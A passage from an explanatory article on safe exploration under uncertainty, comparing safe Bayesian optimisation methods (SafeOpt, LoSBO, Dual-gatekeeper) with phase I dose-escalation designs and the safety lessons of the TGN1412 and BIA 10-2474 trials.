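Here $h$ is the safety threshold and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two speeds. The algorithm starts from a speed $x$ already in the set and assumes the worst case, in which the score at $x$ equals its lower bound and falls at the maximum rate $L$ as the speed changes. It then adds any speed $x'$ where the score would still be at least $h$.

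In the example, suppose the score can change by at most 0.8 per rpm. The lower bound at 100 rpm is 44, which is 24 above the threshold, so the speed can change by 24 / 0.8 = 30 rpm in either direction before the lower bound falls below the threshold. The safe set therefore runs from 70 to 130 rpm.

SafeOpt chooses its next experiment from the safe set, considering only speeds that might be the best or where a run could enlarge the set. A speed is a potential *expander* if a score at its upper bound would add new speeds to the set. At 130 rpm the upper bound is 78, and a score that high would extend the set to about 202 rpm. A speed is a potential *maximiser* if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound so far, 44. Among these speeds, the algorithm picks one with the widest gap between its bounds. Here 70 and 130 rpm tie, and suppose it picks 130.

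If the score at 130 rpm is 56, the lower bound there rises to about 50 and the safe set extends to about 167 rpm. If the score is 30, the safe set extends only to about 136 rpm. The agent updates the model after each result and repeats the cycle.

When all its assumptions hold, SafeOpt avoids unsafe settings with a chosen high probability and converges to the best setting it can reach through safe ones. If growth falls below 20 at 180 rpm but is excellent at 250 rpm, the agent will never try 250. The method also assumes that every experiment returns a number, but some chemical reactions turn out to be impossible to run or measure.

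### The constant behind the confidence bounds

In the example, the safety of each step depends on the multiplier of 2. Two standard deviations would cover about 95% of cases for a single normally distributed quantity. SafeOpt needs something stronger, because its bounds must contain the true curve at every setting and every step at once, except with a small probability $\delta$. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved that one multiplier with this property is

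$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

$R$ describes the size of the noise, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ measurements could give about the curve. $B$ is an upper limit on the curve's *norm*, a number that, for a given kernel, is larger for taller or more jagged curves.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of used a rule of thumb instead, usually a fixed multiplier such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee. Newer formulas are easier to compute but still require $B$, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases. An engineer may know a limit on how much growth can change per rpm, but has no similar way to judge the norm.

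They tested how much this matters on 100 random curves with a norm of 10, for which a valid multiplier must exceed 10. With a multiplier of 2, the bounds failed to contain the whole curve in 27% of simulated data sets on average, though the rate varied widely between curves. They then ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every curve. "Real-β-SafeOpt" is their name for SafeOpt with a valid formula for the multiplier.

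| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst curve | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
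| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The 28.6% figure comes from the worst of the 100 curves, and the average is about 4%. But even 4% is far too high if a violation injures a patient, and a user cannot know beforehand whether their problem resembles the worst curve. Raising the assumed norm as a precaution also has a drawback, because at 20 more than two-thirds of the runs never started.

Even when the norm is known, Real-β-SafeOpt can be unsafe if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues tested it with a kernel that assumed curves were four times smoother than they were. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst curve. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the worst curve cannot have a lower rate than the average, but either rate would be unacceptable where a single violation is a disaster.

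### Separating safety from the model

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is the replacement that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose which experiment looks most useful, but ignores it when deciding which experiments are safe. The safe set becomes

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{\, x : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h \,\},$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the latest measurement and $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. In the stirring example, suppose the error never exceeds 9. After a score of 56 at 130 rpm, the true score there is at least 47, which is 27 above the threshold, so speeds up to about 164 rpm are safe.

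If $L$ and $E$ are correct, LoSBO never leaves the safe settings, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee allows a small probability of error. A bad kernel can make LoSBO waste experiments but cannot make it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect it can fail to in unusual cases, though they saw no such failures in their tests.

In the experiments, LoSBO's slope limit came from the simulated curve itself, with a small margin added, an advantage that a laboratory would not have. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a follow-up for control engineers, suggests deriving the limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An agent can't simply estimate the slope by experimenting, because those experiments would already have to be safe.

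An error in $L$ can be serious. If the score could change by 1.6 per rpm, the true score at 164 rpm might be as low as −7, at which the culture would die. The method also helps little when harm sets in abruptly, as when a reaction runs out of control above a certain temperature. If the score could fall by 40 per rpm, a score of 56 at 130 rpm would extend the safe set by less than 1 rpm.

SafeOpt and LoSBO usually search a grid of settings, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A grid with 100 values for each input has a million points for three inputs and a trillion for six. Fiedler and colleagues therefore developed a version of LoSBO that doesn't use a grid. It searches for good experiments within a ball of safe settings around each measurement. They tested it on simulated problems with up to ten inputs.

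### Other ways to decide what is safe

Lee and Chanona (2025) also identified the grid as a problem in *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*, which compares SafeOpt with three other approaches on a standard simulated chemical reactor. GoOSE explores only to find out whether a promising setting is safe. Another method searches within a *trust region*, a limited area around the current operating point. StableOpt looks for settings that still work well under the worst disturbance. They found that SafeOpt and GoOSE have trouble with continuous inputs because they need a grid, and that SafeOpt, GoOSE and StableOpt can't handle several safety constraints at once. This is a serious problem for a reactor that must stay within limits on both temperature and impurities, for example, although Fiedler and colleagues point to later SafeOpt variants that do handle several constraints.

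*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the grid nor the slope limit. Its safe set contains the settings whose own lower bound is above the threshold, plus any already in the set. In the stirring example, with a multiplier of 2, the safe set would reach about 123 rpm after the first measurement, compared with 130 for SafeOpt.

The method also has a different way of choosing what to measure. SafeOpt looks for the widest gap between the bounds, which can lead it to a speed where measurements are too noisy to be of much use. Bottero and colleagues choose a safe setting $x$ to test, together with another setting $z$ that it would tell them about, to maximise

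$$I\big(y_x;\ \mathbf{1}[s(z) \ge 0]\big).$$

This measure is the expected information that a result $y_x$ would give about whether $z$ is safe. Here $s(z)$ is the safety margin at $z$. The measure ignores uncertainty unrelated to safety. The method uses a separate rule to search for the best setting, and it provably learns the value of the reachable safe optimum to any desired precision.

However, the safety guarantee in Bottero and colleagues' preprint still uses a multiplier that contains $B$. Their method therefore removes the constant that an engineer might know and keeps the one that Fiedler and colleagues say nobody can determine. This may be a good exchange when a limited number of violations is tolerable, but not when every violation must be avoided.

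Another option is to allow some safety violations. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of unsafe trials to a rate above zero that the user chooses, without assuming anything about the shape of the safety constraint. A 5% rate might be acceptable when a robot could lose a pipette tip, but not when a drug could destroy a patient's liver. Fiedler and colleagues note that SafeOpt is a poor choice when a few crashes do no lasting damage, because tolerating crashes allows bolder exploration and can lead to better results.

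The settings that are safe can also change over time, for instance as equipment wears out. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* introduces TVSafeOpt, whose kernel relates measurements by both their settings and when they were made. On synthetic data, TVSafeOpt was safer than SafeOpt and found better settings. It also stayed within the safety limits in a case study of gas compressors.

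### Dual-gatekeeper: check the probe and the way back

SafeOpt treats each experiment as a separate trial, but a vehicle or a patient carries the effects of one action into the next. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou designed a method for this case in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025). *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) extended it under the name Dual-gatekeeper. The method assumes that engineers know the equations of motion, and that for any constant they don't know exactly, such as a drone's air resistance, they know a range that contains it.

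Each planning cycle has the following steps:

1. The planner works out how to continue the mission without deliberate exploration. This is the *backup plan*.
2. It then generates manoeuvres of different lengths that should reveal more about the unknown constants, and pairs each one with a backup plan to follow afterwards.
3. It rejects every pair that fails a safety check. For the drone, the planner calculates a *tube*, the region that contains every path the drone might take given the values still possible for the constants and any disturbance up to a known size. The tube must avoid all obstacles and end inside the tube of the backup plan.
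4. It rejects every manoeuvre that would exceed the exploration budget. The cost of a manoeuvre is how much more it should cost than its backup plan over the same period, and the planner adds this to what it has already spent.
5. Of the manoeuvres that remain, it chooses the one that should narrow the ranges most, with a preference for short ones.
6. If none remain, it follows the shortest backup plan that passed the safety check. If no backup plan passed either, it continues with the plan to which it had already committed.

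The new measurements then rule out some values of the constants. Suppose the air-resistance coefficient lies between 0 and 1, the drone measures twice the coefficient, and the error is at most 0.2. A reading of 1.0 narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.6. During a gentle manoeuvre, the drone might measure only a tenth of the coefficient. A reading of 0.05 with the same error would rule out nothing, so ordinary flying may not be enough to learn the coefficient.

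The planner uses an information bonus only to suggest manoeuvres in the second step. A large bonus may lead it to suggest manoeuvres that are risky or use much of the budget, but these must still pass the safety and budget checks, so no expected gain can override the safety limit.

### Drones and racing cars

Naveed and colleagues first tested the method on simulated four-rotor drones. Each mission had a penalty score that included control effort and distance from the goal, and it could be at most 110% of the score for a cautious planner that never learned. The actual scores were 82.5% of the cautious planner's with one unknown constant and 81.3% with two. In the second test, in a narrow corridor, the safety check rejected many of the suggested manoeuvres. As a result, the range of possible values narrowed by only 34% for one constant and by 89% for the other.

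These tests did not show whether the lower cost came from probing or from learning during normal flight. The 2026 tests distinguished between the two. The table gives the cost as a percentage of the cost without learning, for three quadrotor courses and a simulated car race with unknown tyre grip.

| Method | Quadrotor 1 | Quadrotor 2 | Quadrotor 3 | Car race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without probing | 70.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 14.9 |
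| Fixed bonus for information | 91.3 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 15.3 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 64.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 14.5 |

Learning without probing provided most of the benefit. Probing reduced the cost by a further 7 percentage points on the first quadrotor course and by about 1 point or less in the other cases. In the race, a lap took 245 seconds without learning, 77.1 with learning alone and 76.4 with Dual-gatekeeper. The results include no measure of variation between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

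The fixed bonus did worse than learning without probing in every case. It narrowed the ranges slightly more than Dual-gatekeeper did, but the agent gave up performance to learn things it didn't need to know. During the race, it spent 71 to 76 seconds on informative driving, depending on the size of the bonus, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper. Dual-gatekeeper used at most 0.81 of the 12.98 units in its budget on the quadrotor courses and 0.66 of 8 in the race. Because it never came close to using up the budget, these tests provide little evidence of how well the budget works as a limit.

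### When the safety check allows some failures

The safety check in the race was weaker because the car had no backup plan that was safe by design. The planner simulated each plan 1,000 times with random values for tyre grip and disturbances, and counted the failures. From that count it calculated an upper bound on the probability of failure, and it rejected the plan if the bound was above a chosen tolerance.

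In a test on a slippery track, the planner with a tolerance of 1% chose a manoeuvre with no failures in 1,000 simulations, and the car stayed within its limits for all eight seconds of the test. With a tolerance of 5%, the planner chose a manoeuvre with 22 failures, and with 10%, one with 66. In both cases, the car exceeded the limit on tyre forces. These are single runs, so they do not give failure rates, but they show that a car can exceed a limit during a manoeuvre that passed the check.

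Even with no failures in 1,000 simulations, the upper bound was 0.71%. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 this way would require more than 700,000 simulations without a failure. The tolerance, 5% in the main race results, applies to each planning decision separately, as the Mars rover's return requirement does, so the risks can add up over a lap. The exploration budget does not prevent this because it limits only predicted costs.

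### What each guarantee rests on

| Method | Needed at the start | Assumed about the system | Assumed about errors | Needed after a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe setting | Suitable kernel, known limits on norm and slope | Random, of known size | Nothing |
| Bottero and colleagues | A safe setting | Suitable kernel, known limit on norm | Random, of known size | Nothing |
| LoSBO | A safe setting | Known limit on slope | Never above a known maximum | Nothing |
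| Dual-gatekeeper, drone | A range for each constant and a safe plan | Known equations, constants that do not change | Disturbances below a known maximum | A backup plan |
| Dual-gatekeeper, car | A range for each constant and a plan that passes the check | As above, plus realistic random simulations | As above | A safe fallback path |

A chemist can usually provide a safe starting point, such as a recipe that has worked many times. But in the first human trial of a drug, the only dose doctors know is safe may be zero. Choosing the first dose above zero then depends on a slope limit or model from animal studies, which may not apply to people.

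The model is harder to justify for a patient than for a drone. Drone designers have well-tested equations of motion with a few unknown constants, whereas doctors often do not know the right equations for a disease. Dual-gatekeeper also assumes that the constants stay the same throughout the mission. If a patient's kidneys start to fail, the rate at which the body removes the drug may move outside the range that the agent considers possible, and the safety check would then not cover the patient's actual rate.

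A simple mistake can cause an error larger than the assumed limit. If someone mislabels a sample and the agent records a growth score of 56 instead of the true 30, LoSBO would approve speeds up to about 164 rpm, where the true score could be as low as 3. Dual-gatekeeper may never recover from such a mistake. Its ranges can only get narrower, so once a bad measurement has excluded the true value, later measurements cannot restore it. A laboratory could reduce this danger by repeating any measurement before using it to extend the safe set.

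A backup plan also has to work after the probe has begun. In the drone example, the planner checked beforehand that the drone could return to its earlier route. A doctor can stop prescribing a drug but cannot remove a dose the patient has already absorbed, so a safety check has to cover the dose's whole effect on the body, including any effects after treatment stops.

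## Dose-escalation trials

In a phase I cancer trial, doctors give a new drug to a few patients, wait to see who has serious side effects, and use the results to choose the next patients' dose. Each patient needs a dose that might slow the tumour without doing too much damage, and doctors need to learn which dose that is so they can treat later patients. Every dose is therefore both a treatment and a probe, which makes these trials a clear medical case of dual control.

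Bartroff and Lai explain that a cancer drug may help only at doses that seriously harm some patients, and that its benefits can take a long time to appear, while its toxicity usually shows up soon. Doctors therefore guide the trial by counting the *dose-limiting toxicities* that occur within a fixed period after treatment. These are side effects above a severity defined in the protocol. The goal is to find the *maximum tolerated dose*, the highest dose whose probability of serious toxicity is at or below a chosen target. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) reports that the target is typically between 20% and 35%, and that doctors usually choose among three to ten doses.

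### Three rules on the same patients

Suppose a trial can use 20, 40, 60 or 80 milligrams, has a target of 30%, and treats patients in groups of three, starting at 20 milligrams.

The oldest of the common rules, *3+3*, needs no model. Three patients get a dose, and if none has serious toxicity, the next group gets a higher one. Otherwise, three more patients get the same dose. If only one of the six has serious toxicity, the dose goes up. If two or more do, the trial stops and investigators declare the next lower dose to be the maximum tolerated dose.

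The *continual reassessment method* estimates the toxicity rate at every dose from all the results so far and gives the next patients the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target. *Escalation with overdose control* uses the same kind of model to estimate the probability that each dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose, and picks the highest dose for which that probability is at most, say, 25%.

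Both of these need a model. Suppose the toxicity rate is 5%, 10% and 20% at three, two and one steps below the maximum tolerated dose, 30% at that dose, and 50%, 70% and 85% at one, two and three steps above it. Initially, each of the four doses has a 25% chance of being the maximum tolerated dose. If three patients then take 20 milligrams without serious toxicity, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that 20 milligrams is the maximum tolerated dose from 25% to 14%, because three safe results in a row are less likely if it is the maximum than if any of the other doses is.

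The table follows five groups of patients. The percentages are the model's estimates after each group, and the last three columns give each rule's choice for the next group.

| Group's dose | Serious toxicity | Estimated toxicity at 40 mg | Estimated toxicity at 60 mg | Chance that 60 mg is too high | 3+3 | Continual reassessment | Overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 0 of 3 | 23% | 36% | 35% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
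| 40 mg | 1 of 3 | 25% | 39% | 42% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 mg | 0 of 3 | 19% | 32% | 24% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 mg | 2 of 3 | 25% | 39% | 46% | Stop, declare 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 mg | 0 of 3 | 21% | 34% | 31% | – | 60 | 40 |

After the first group, the continual reassessment method would have selected 60 milligrams, since 36% is closer to the target than 23%. It selected 40 milligrams only because most trials forbid skipping a dose.

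The three rules lead to different decisions after the fourth group. Under 3+3, two toxicities at 60 milligrams end the trial. But if the toxicity rate at 60 milligrams were 30%, two or more patients in a group of three would have serious toxicity 22% of the time, so the result could easily be bad luck. The other two rules lower the dose to 40 milligrams and continue the trial. After three more patients take 40 milligrams without toxicity, the continual reassessment method returns to 60, while overdose control does not yet allow it because the risk of an overdose is still above 25%.

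Bartroff and Lai show that the 25% limit follows from penalising each milligram of overdose three times as heavily as a milligram of underdose. Raising the dose slightly adds 3 units of penalty if the dose is already above the patient's maximum and removes 1 unit otherwise, so the expected increase and decrease are equal when the chance of being above the maximum is 25%. The version of the continual reassessment method in their comparison penalises both errors equally.

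The 3+3 rule tends to stop too low. If the true rates at the four doses are 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, the right dose is 60 milligrams. A trial following the rule moves past a dose with a 10% rate 91% of the time, past one with a 20% rate 71% of the time, and past one with a 30% rate 49% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the rule ends on a lower dose, or none, in 68% of trials and selects 60 milligrams in only 26%.

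### Adding a dose chosen for learning

Overdose control and the continual reassessment method both choose the dose that looks best for the next patient, so they can settle on a wrong dose in the way that best-intention designs do. Bartroff and Lai's first proposal deliberately moves away from that dose:

$$x_k = (1-\varepsilon_k)\,m_k + \varepsilon_k\,\ell_k.$$

Here $m_k$ is the treatment dose for patient $k$, as set by overdose control. The learning dose $\ell_k$ is the dose expected to reveal the most about how steeply toxicity rises, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the weight on learning. If the treatment dose is 200 milligrams, the learning dose is 300 milligrams and the weight is 0.1, the patient gets 210 milligrams.

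To find the weight, they used the approximate dynamic programming described earlier and recorded how far the best dose in its simulations lay from $m_k$ towards $\ell_k$. They fitted a line that relates this distance to the remaining uncertainty. For a ten-patient trial, the result was

$$\varepsilon_k = 0.096 + 0.02\,s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the present standard deviation of the belief about the maximum tolerated dose, divided by its value at the start. This gives learning a weight of about 12% for the first patient and never less than about 10%.

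They then repeated the simulations, assuming that the new design would choose the later doses. The second formula was $-0.72 + 0.94\,s_k$, or zero if that is negative. It puts 22% of the weight on learning at first and none once the standard deviation has fallen by about a quarter. This design probes early and then stops probing, as dual control predicts.

The second formula was also better for patients than the first. Bartroff and Lai's total loss (harm to trial patients plus the loss from an error in the final estimate) was 0.84 under overdose control, 0.75 with the first formula and 0.71 with the second. The share of patients who received more than the maximum tolerated dose was 22% under overdose control, 38% with the first formula and 28% with the second. Even the second formula therefore gained information partly by overdosing more patients than overdose control did.

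### How the designs compared

Bartroff and Lai's larger comparison imitated a real trial of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, with 24 patients and doses from 140 to 425 milligrams per square metre of body surface. The target was one in three. "Full simulation" means simulating the rest of the trial before each dose, and "mixed dose" means the first formula above. The error is the root mean square error of the final estimate, apparently expressed as a fraction of the dose range. Each row summarises 2,000 simulated trials.

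| Design | Total loss | Error of final dose | Patients with serious toxicity | Patients above the maximum tolerated dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 0.81 | 0.126 | 27.7% | 29.2% |
| Mixed dose | 0.92 | 0.128 | 24.7% | 23.5% |
| Overdose control | 1.13 | 0.138 | 26.2% | 19.7% |
| Continual reassessment | 1.65 | 0.118 | 36.4% | 62.7% |
| Learning dose only | 1.71 | 0.126 | 23.4% | 12.4% |
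| D-optimal with a strict overdose limit | 1.96 | 0.143 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 3+3, ten doses | 1.87 | 0.138 | 17.1% | 0.9% |
| 3+3, twenty doses | 2.19 | 0.161 | 14.1% | 0.8% |

The full simulation's total loss was 28% lower than overdose control's and about half that of continual reassessment. The paper's text gives the second reduction as 35%, which does not match its figures. The loss counts overdoses three times as heavily as underdoses, which puts continual reassessment at a disadvantage. When Bartroff and Lai penalised both errors equally, continual reassessment beat overdose control, but the full simulation still did best.

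The designs differ much less in how accurately they find the dose than in how many patients get too much or too little. On the fluorouracil scale, the errors range from about 34 to 46 milligrams per square metre, and most of the differences between designs are about as large as the standard errors Bartroff and Lai report. With ten dose levels, 3+3 was as accurate as overdose control, which Bartroff and Lai attribute to a lucky choice of dose levels. With twenty levels, 3+3 did worst of all the designs. But nearly two-thirds of the patients in the continual reassessment trials received more than the maximum tolerated dose, compared with fewer than one in a hundred under 3+3.

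The full simulation is also slow. One simulated trial took 49 minutes on a desktop computer of the time, while the mixed dose took 0.4 seconds.

In a second proposal, *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011), Bartroff and Lai choose each dose by minimising the sum of the individual risk of the current dose and a collective risk that represents the interests of other patients. They reported that this design did better than existing Bayesian designs on the accuracy of the final dose, on toxicity and overdose rates, and on losses that reflect both individual and collective ethics.

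All these designs rely on the investigators' initial beliefs. Bartroff and Lai also simulated trials in which the true maximum tolerated dose was much lower than expected, 15% of the way up the range. Overdose control then gave too high a dose to 46% of patients, compared with 65% for continual reassessment and 39% for the full simulation. The 25% limit applies to a probability calculated from the initial beliefs, so it offers little protection when they are wrong.

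Their remedy is to begin cautiously. For the first quarter of the trial, two patients in each group of three take a dose chosen by a modified 3+3 rule, and the third takes the dose that overdose control recommends. This tests the model before the trial depends on it. The cautious start lowered the full simulation's overdose rate from 39% to 33%, but lowered the rate for the mixed dose only from 42% to 41%.

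### Up-and-down designs

Another approach, the *up-and-down* design, uses no model. It moves the dose by at most one step at a time, based on the last few results, and can return to doses already used. *Up-and-Down* (Oron and Flournoy, 2024) describes several versions. One raises the dose after two patients in a row at the same level have no toxicity and lowers it after any toxicity. The doses then cluster around the point where there is a 50% chance that two patients in a row have no toxicity, so $(1-p)^2 = 0.5$ and the toxicity rate $p$ is about 29%.

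Another version treats patients in groups of three. The dose goes up if no one in a group has a toxicity, stays the same if one patient does, and goes down if two or three do. This rule needs no calculation, and in the invented trial above it would have chosen 40, 40, 60, 40 and 60 milligrams for the groups after the first, the same doses as the continual reassessment method.

The rule looks almost the same as 3+3, but Oron and Flournoy insist that 3+3 is not an up-and-down design. A 3+3 trial stops before more than six patients have received any one dose, and it never returns to a dose after leaving it for a lower one, so one unlucky group can decide the result.

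The main argument for up-and-down designs is their robustness. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, used simulations to compare them with designs that always give the estimated maximum tolerated dose. Both kinds found the right dose about equally often, but under the estimate-based designs, the number of patients treated at that dose varied widely between simulated trials. Reordering the same simulated patients could change the results a great deal, because the first few patients had a disproportionate influence on which dose the trial settled on. A design that treats many patients at the right dose on average may therefore still perform badly in the one trial a hospital runs.

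Oron and Hoff also examined published trials. In one, by Pisters and colleagues, the continual reassessment method worked well. It gave 23 consecutive patients the third of four doses, and 7 of them had serious toxicity, almost exactly the 30% target. A second trial from the same hospital, by Mathew and colleagues, allowed the method to skip doses. The first six patients received the third of six levels and had no serious toxicity, so the trial jumped to the sixth level, where three of four patients had it. The trial then dropped to the fourth level, where five of six had it, and then to the third, where three of another six had it. In total, 11 of 22 patients had serious toxicity. The investigators recommended the third level, although by Oron and Hoff's recalculation the model favoured the second, which no patient had received.

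In a third trial, by Neuenschwander and colleagues, 16 patients had no toxicity at the lowest four of 15 dose levels, and the investigators skipped to the seventh. Both patients at that level had serious toxicity, yet the model recommended going up to the ninth. The model had been set up with the assumption that the tenth level was about right, and two bad results were not enough to outweigh that assumption. The team put the trial on hold and replaced the model.

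These failures show that the method needs limits on how fast it can escalate, not that up-and-down designs are always better for patients. An up-and-down trial keeps moving between neighbouring doses even after the evidence clearly favours one, so some patients are knowingly given the less suitable dose. In return, it keeps checking the neighbouring doses, which Azriel and colleagues' inconsistency theorem suggests a trial must do if it cannot rely on a model.

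Randomised choice can also be unsafe without other limits. Aziz and colleagues recommend variants of Thompson sampling, which give each dose with the probability that it is the maximum tolerated dose. They prove that under the simplest variant, the number of patients given a wrong dose grows only logarithmically with the trial's size, and in their simulations more elaborate variants typically beat established designs. But after the five groups in the invented trial, plain Thompson sampling would have a 30% chance of giving the next patient 80 milligrams, a dose nobody in the trial has taken, even though two of the three patients on 60 milligrams had serious toxicity.

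### Why 3+3 has lasted

Statisticians have criticised the 3+3 design since at least 1989. Bartroff and Lai recount that in 1990 O'Quigley and colleagues called the performance of such designs "dismal" because they ignore all but the last three or six results. The 3+3 design also has no stated target toxicity rate. Two toxicities in six patients suggest a target of one in three, but the rule doesn't ensure that the dose it selects has that rate. Yet Bartroff and Lai, and Oron and Hoff two years later, describe the rule as still widely used.

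Bartroff and Lai attribute this to the duty to protect the patients now in the trial, and their simulations support that explanation. A doctor who follows 3+3 will almost never overdose a patient, while the harm from too low a dose falls largely on people the doctor will not meet. A nurse can also apply the rule without a computer. In *Dynamic Programming for Response-Adaptive Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Nasrollahzadeh and Khademi (2021) call complexity and computing time a major obstacle to adaptive dosing in phase II. The same objection applied to a phase I design that needed 49 minutes of computing.

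Avoiding computation is now a weak reason to keep the 3+3 rule. The calculations for the five groups in the table take only a few lines of arithmetic, and a trial team can print every possible decision before the first patient enrols. The risk of trusting a wrong model is a more serious reason, but an up-and-down rule or a cautious first stage addresses it without the weaknesses of 3+3.

### Two disasters that no dosing formula prevented

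The rules above assume that harm rises gradually with the dose and appears within the observation period, but this assumption failed in two trials in healthy volunteers.

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated the immune system's T cells. In March 2006, six men in London became the first people to receive it, at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no harm in monkeys. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) reports that all six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes and were critically ill within 16 hours, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

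No escalation rule could have helped, because this was the lowest dose in the trial and there were no earlier human results to learn from. The large safety margin came from tests in a species whose T cells responded differently. Later calculations suggested that the first dose would occupy about 90% of the antibody's target receptors, so in biological terms it was close to a full dose. Staff also gave the injections about ten minutes apart, so nearly everyone had received the drug before staff could notice the first man's symptoms.

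The experimental drug BIA 10-2474 blocked an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like molecules. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat et al., 2016) reports that 84 volunteers in France had taken it without severe side effects, in single doses of up to 100 milligrams or repeated doses of up to 20. In January 2016, six more began taking 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth day one of them became ill and went to hospital, and the next morning staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man to fall ill died, and the paper describes two others who developed brain lesions and were left with lasting problems of memory or coordination.

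With no severe effects in 84 people, the average risk at the earlier doses was probably below 3.5%, so any of the rules in this section would have approved a higher dose. But that estimate doesn't account for a poison that builds up over several days or a threshold between 20 and 50 milligrams. A safety check that assumes a limit on how steeply harm can rise would have failed for the same reason.

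### Limits outside the formula

Regulators have responded with limits that apply whatever the model predicts. The European Medicines Agency issued guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007, after the TGN1412 trial, and revised it in 2017, after the French trial.

A low starting dose is the main protection when there are no human results. Developers of riskier drugs can estimate the *minimum anticipated biological effect level*, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, and start around there instead of dividing a harmless animal dose by a safety factor. In 2026, the FDA announced draft guidance on using computer models of the body's biology to choose such doses. This approach protects people only as well as developers understand the biology, although an error at a barely active dose is likely to do less harm than an error at a full dose.

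*Sentinel dosing* means treating one person first and waiting before treating the rest of the group. If the London researchers had waited even two hours after the first injection, one man would probably have become critically ill instead of six. The wait has to be long enough for the harm to appear. A day's wait would have made no difference in the French trial because the first serious symptoms came on the fifth day.

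*Stopping rules* state in advance which events halt dosing. For trials that do not escalate the dose, FDA training slides give the example of halting after one death from a side effect or two life-threatening side effects. The same slides list common mistakes, including escalating aggressively and ignoring toxicity in patients whom the protocol excludes from dose evaluation. In the French trial, a rule that paused dosing whenever a volunteer went to hospital would have prevented the other five from receiving their last dose, though it could not have saved the first man.

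These limits reduce the number of people harmed before anyone notices, without requiring anyone to predict the harm. They also sacrifice little information, because the second patient's result is almost as useful if it arrives a few days later.

The FDA's *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), a draft from November 2026, covers first-in-human trials and other early trials of drugs that have had little testing in people. It is not binding, and the agency is taking comments until 11 January 2027. According to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026), the FDA asks sponsors to specify an escalation design in advance. The design may follow fixed rules or a model, so trials do not have to abandon 3+3. The FDA also recommends that doctors watch for dose-limiting toxicity for at least one full treatment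 cycle.

The draft also covers *accelerated titration*, in which each dose goes to a single patient until side effects appear. The trial should switch to larger groups, such as three or more patients, after almost any side effect of grade 2 (moderate) or worse, even if doctors do not think the drug caused it. This slows the trial well before toxicity becomes severe and prevents doctors from justifying continued single-patient dosing by attributing the side effect to something else.

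### Does slow escalation leave patients with too little?

Critics object that this caution wastes the participation of patients who have few treatments left. Bartroff and Lai cite a 1991 review by Von Hoff and Turner, which found that response rates in phase I trials were low and that many patients received doses that later proved too low to treat their disease.

A simple calculation supports the complaint. If a trial starts at 1 milligram and doubles the dose until it reaches 64, there are six dose levels before the last one. With three patients at each, 18 people take less than the final dose, and half of them take no more than a sixteenth of it. Starting lower, as the response to TGN1412 requires, adds more such patients. With one patient per level, only six people take a lower dose, but each level is tested less thoroughly. At a dose that seriously harms 30% of people, a single patient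 will show no serious toxicity 70% of the time, while a group of three will show none only 34% of the time. The FDA's grade 2 trigger is meant to compensate for this by responding to milder toxicity.

The complaint also depends on higher doses working better. This is a reasonable assumption for traditional chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells, but Aziz and colleagues point out that the benefit of some newer targeted drugs levels off once the drug has saturated its target. Patients may then get the full benefit with fewer side effects at doses well below the maximum tolerated dose. Toxicity may also be too rare to guide the choice of dose, so doctors have to measure benefit as well. The FDA, in its guidance on cancer drug dosages, describes the search for the maximum tolerated dose as the historical approach.

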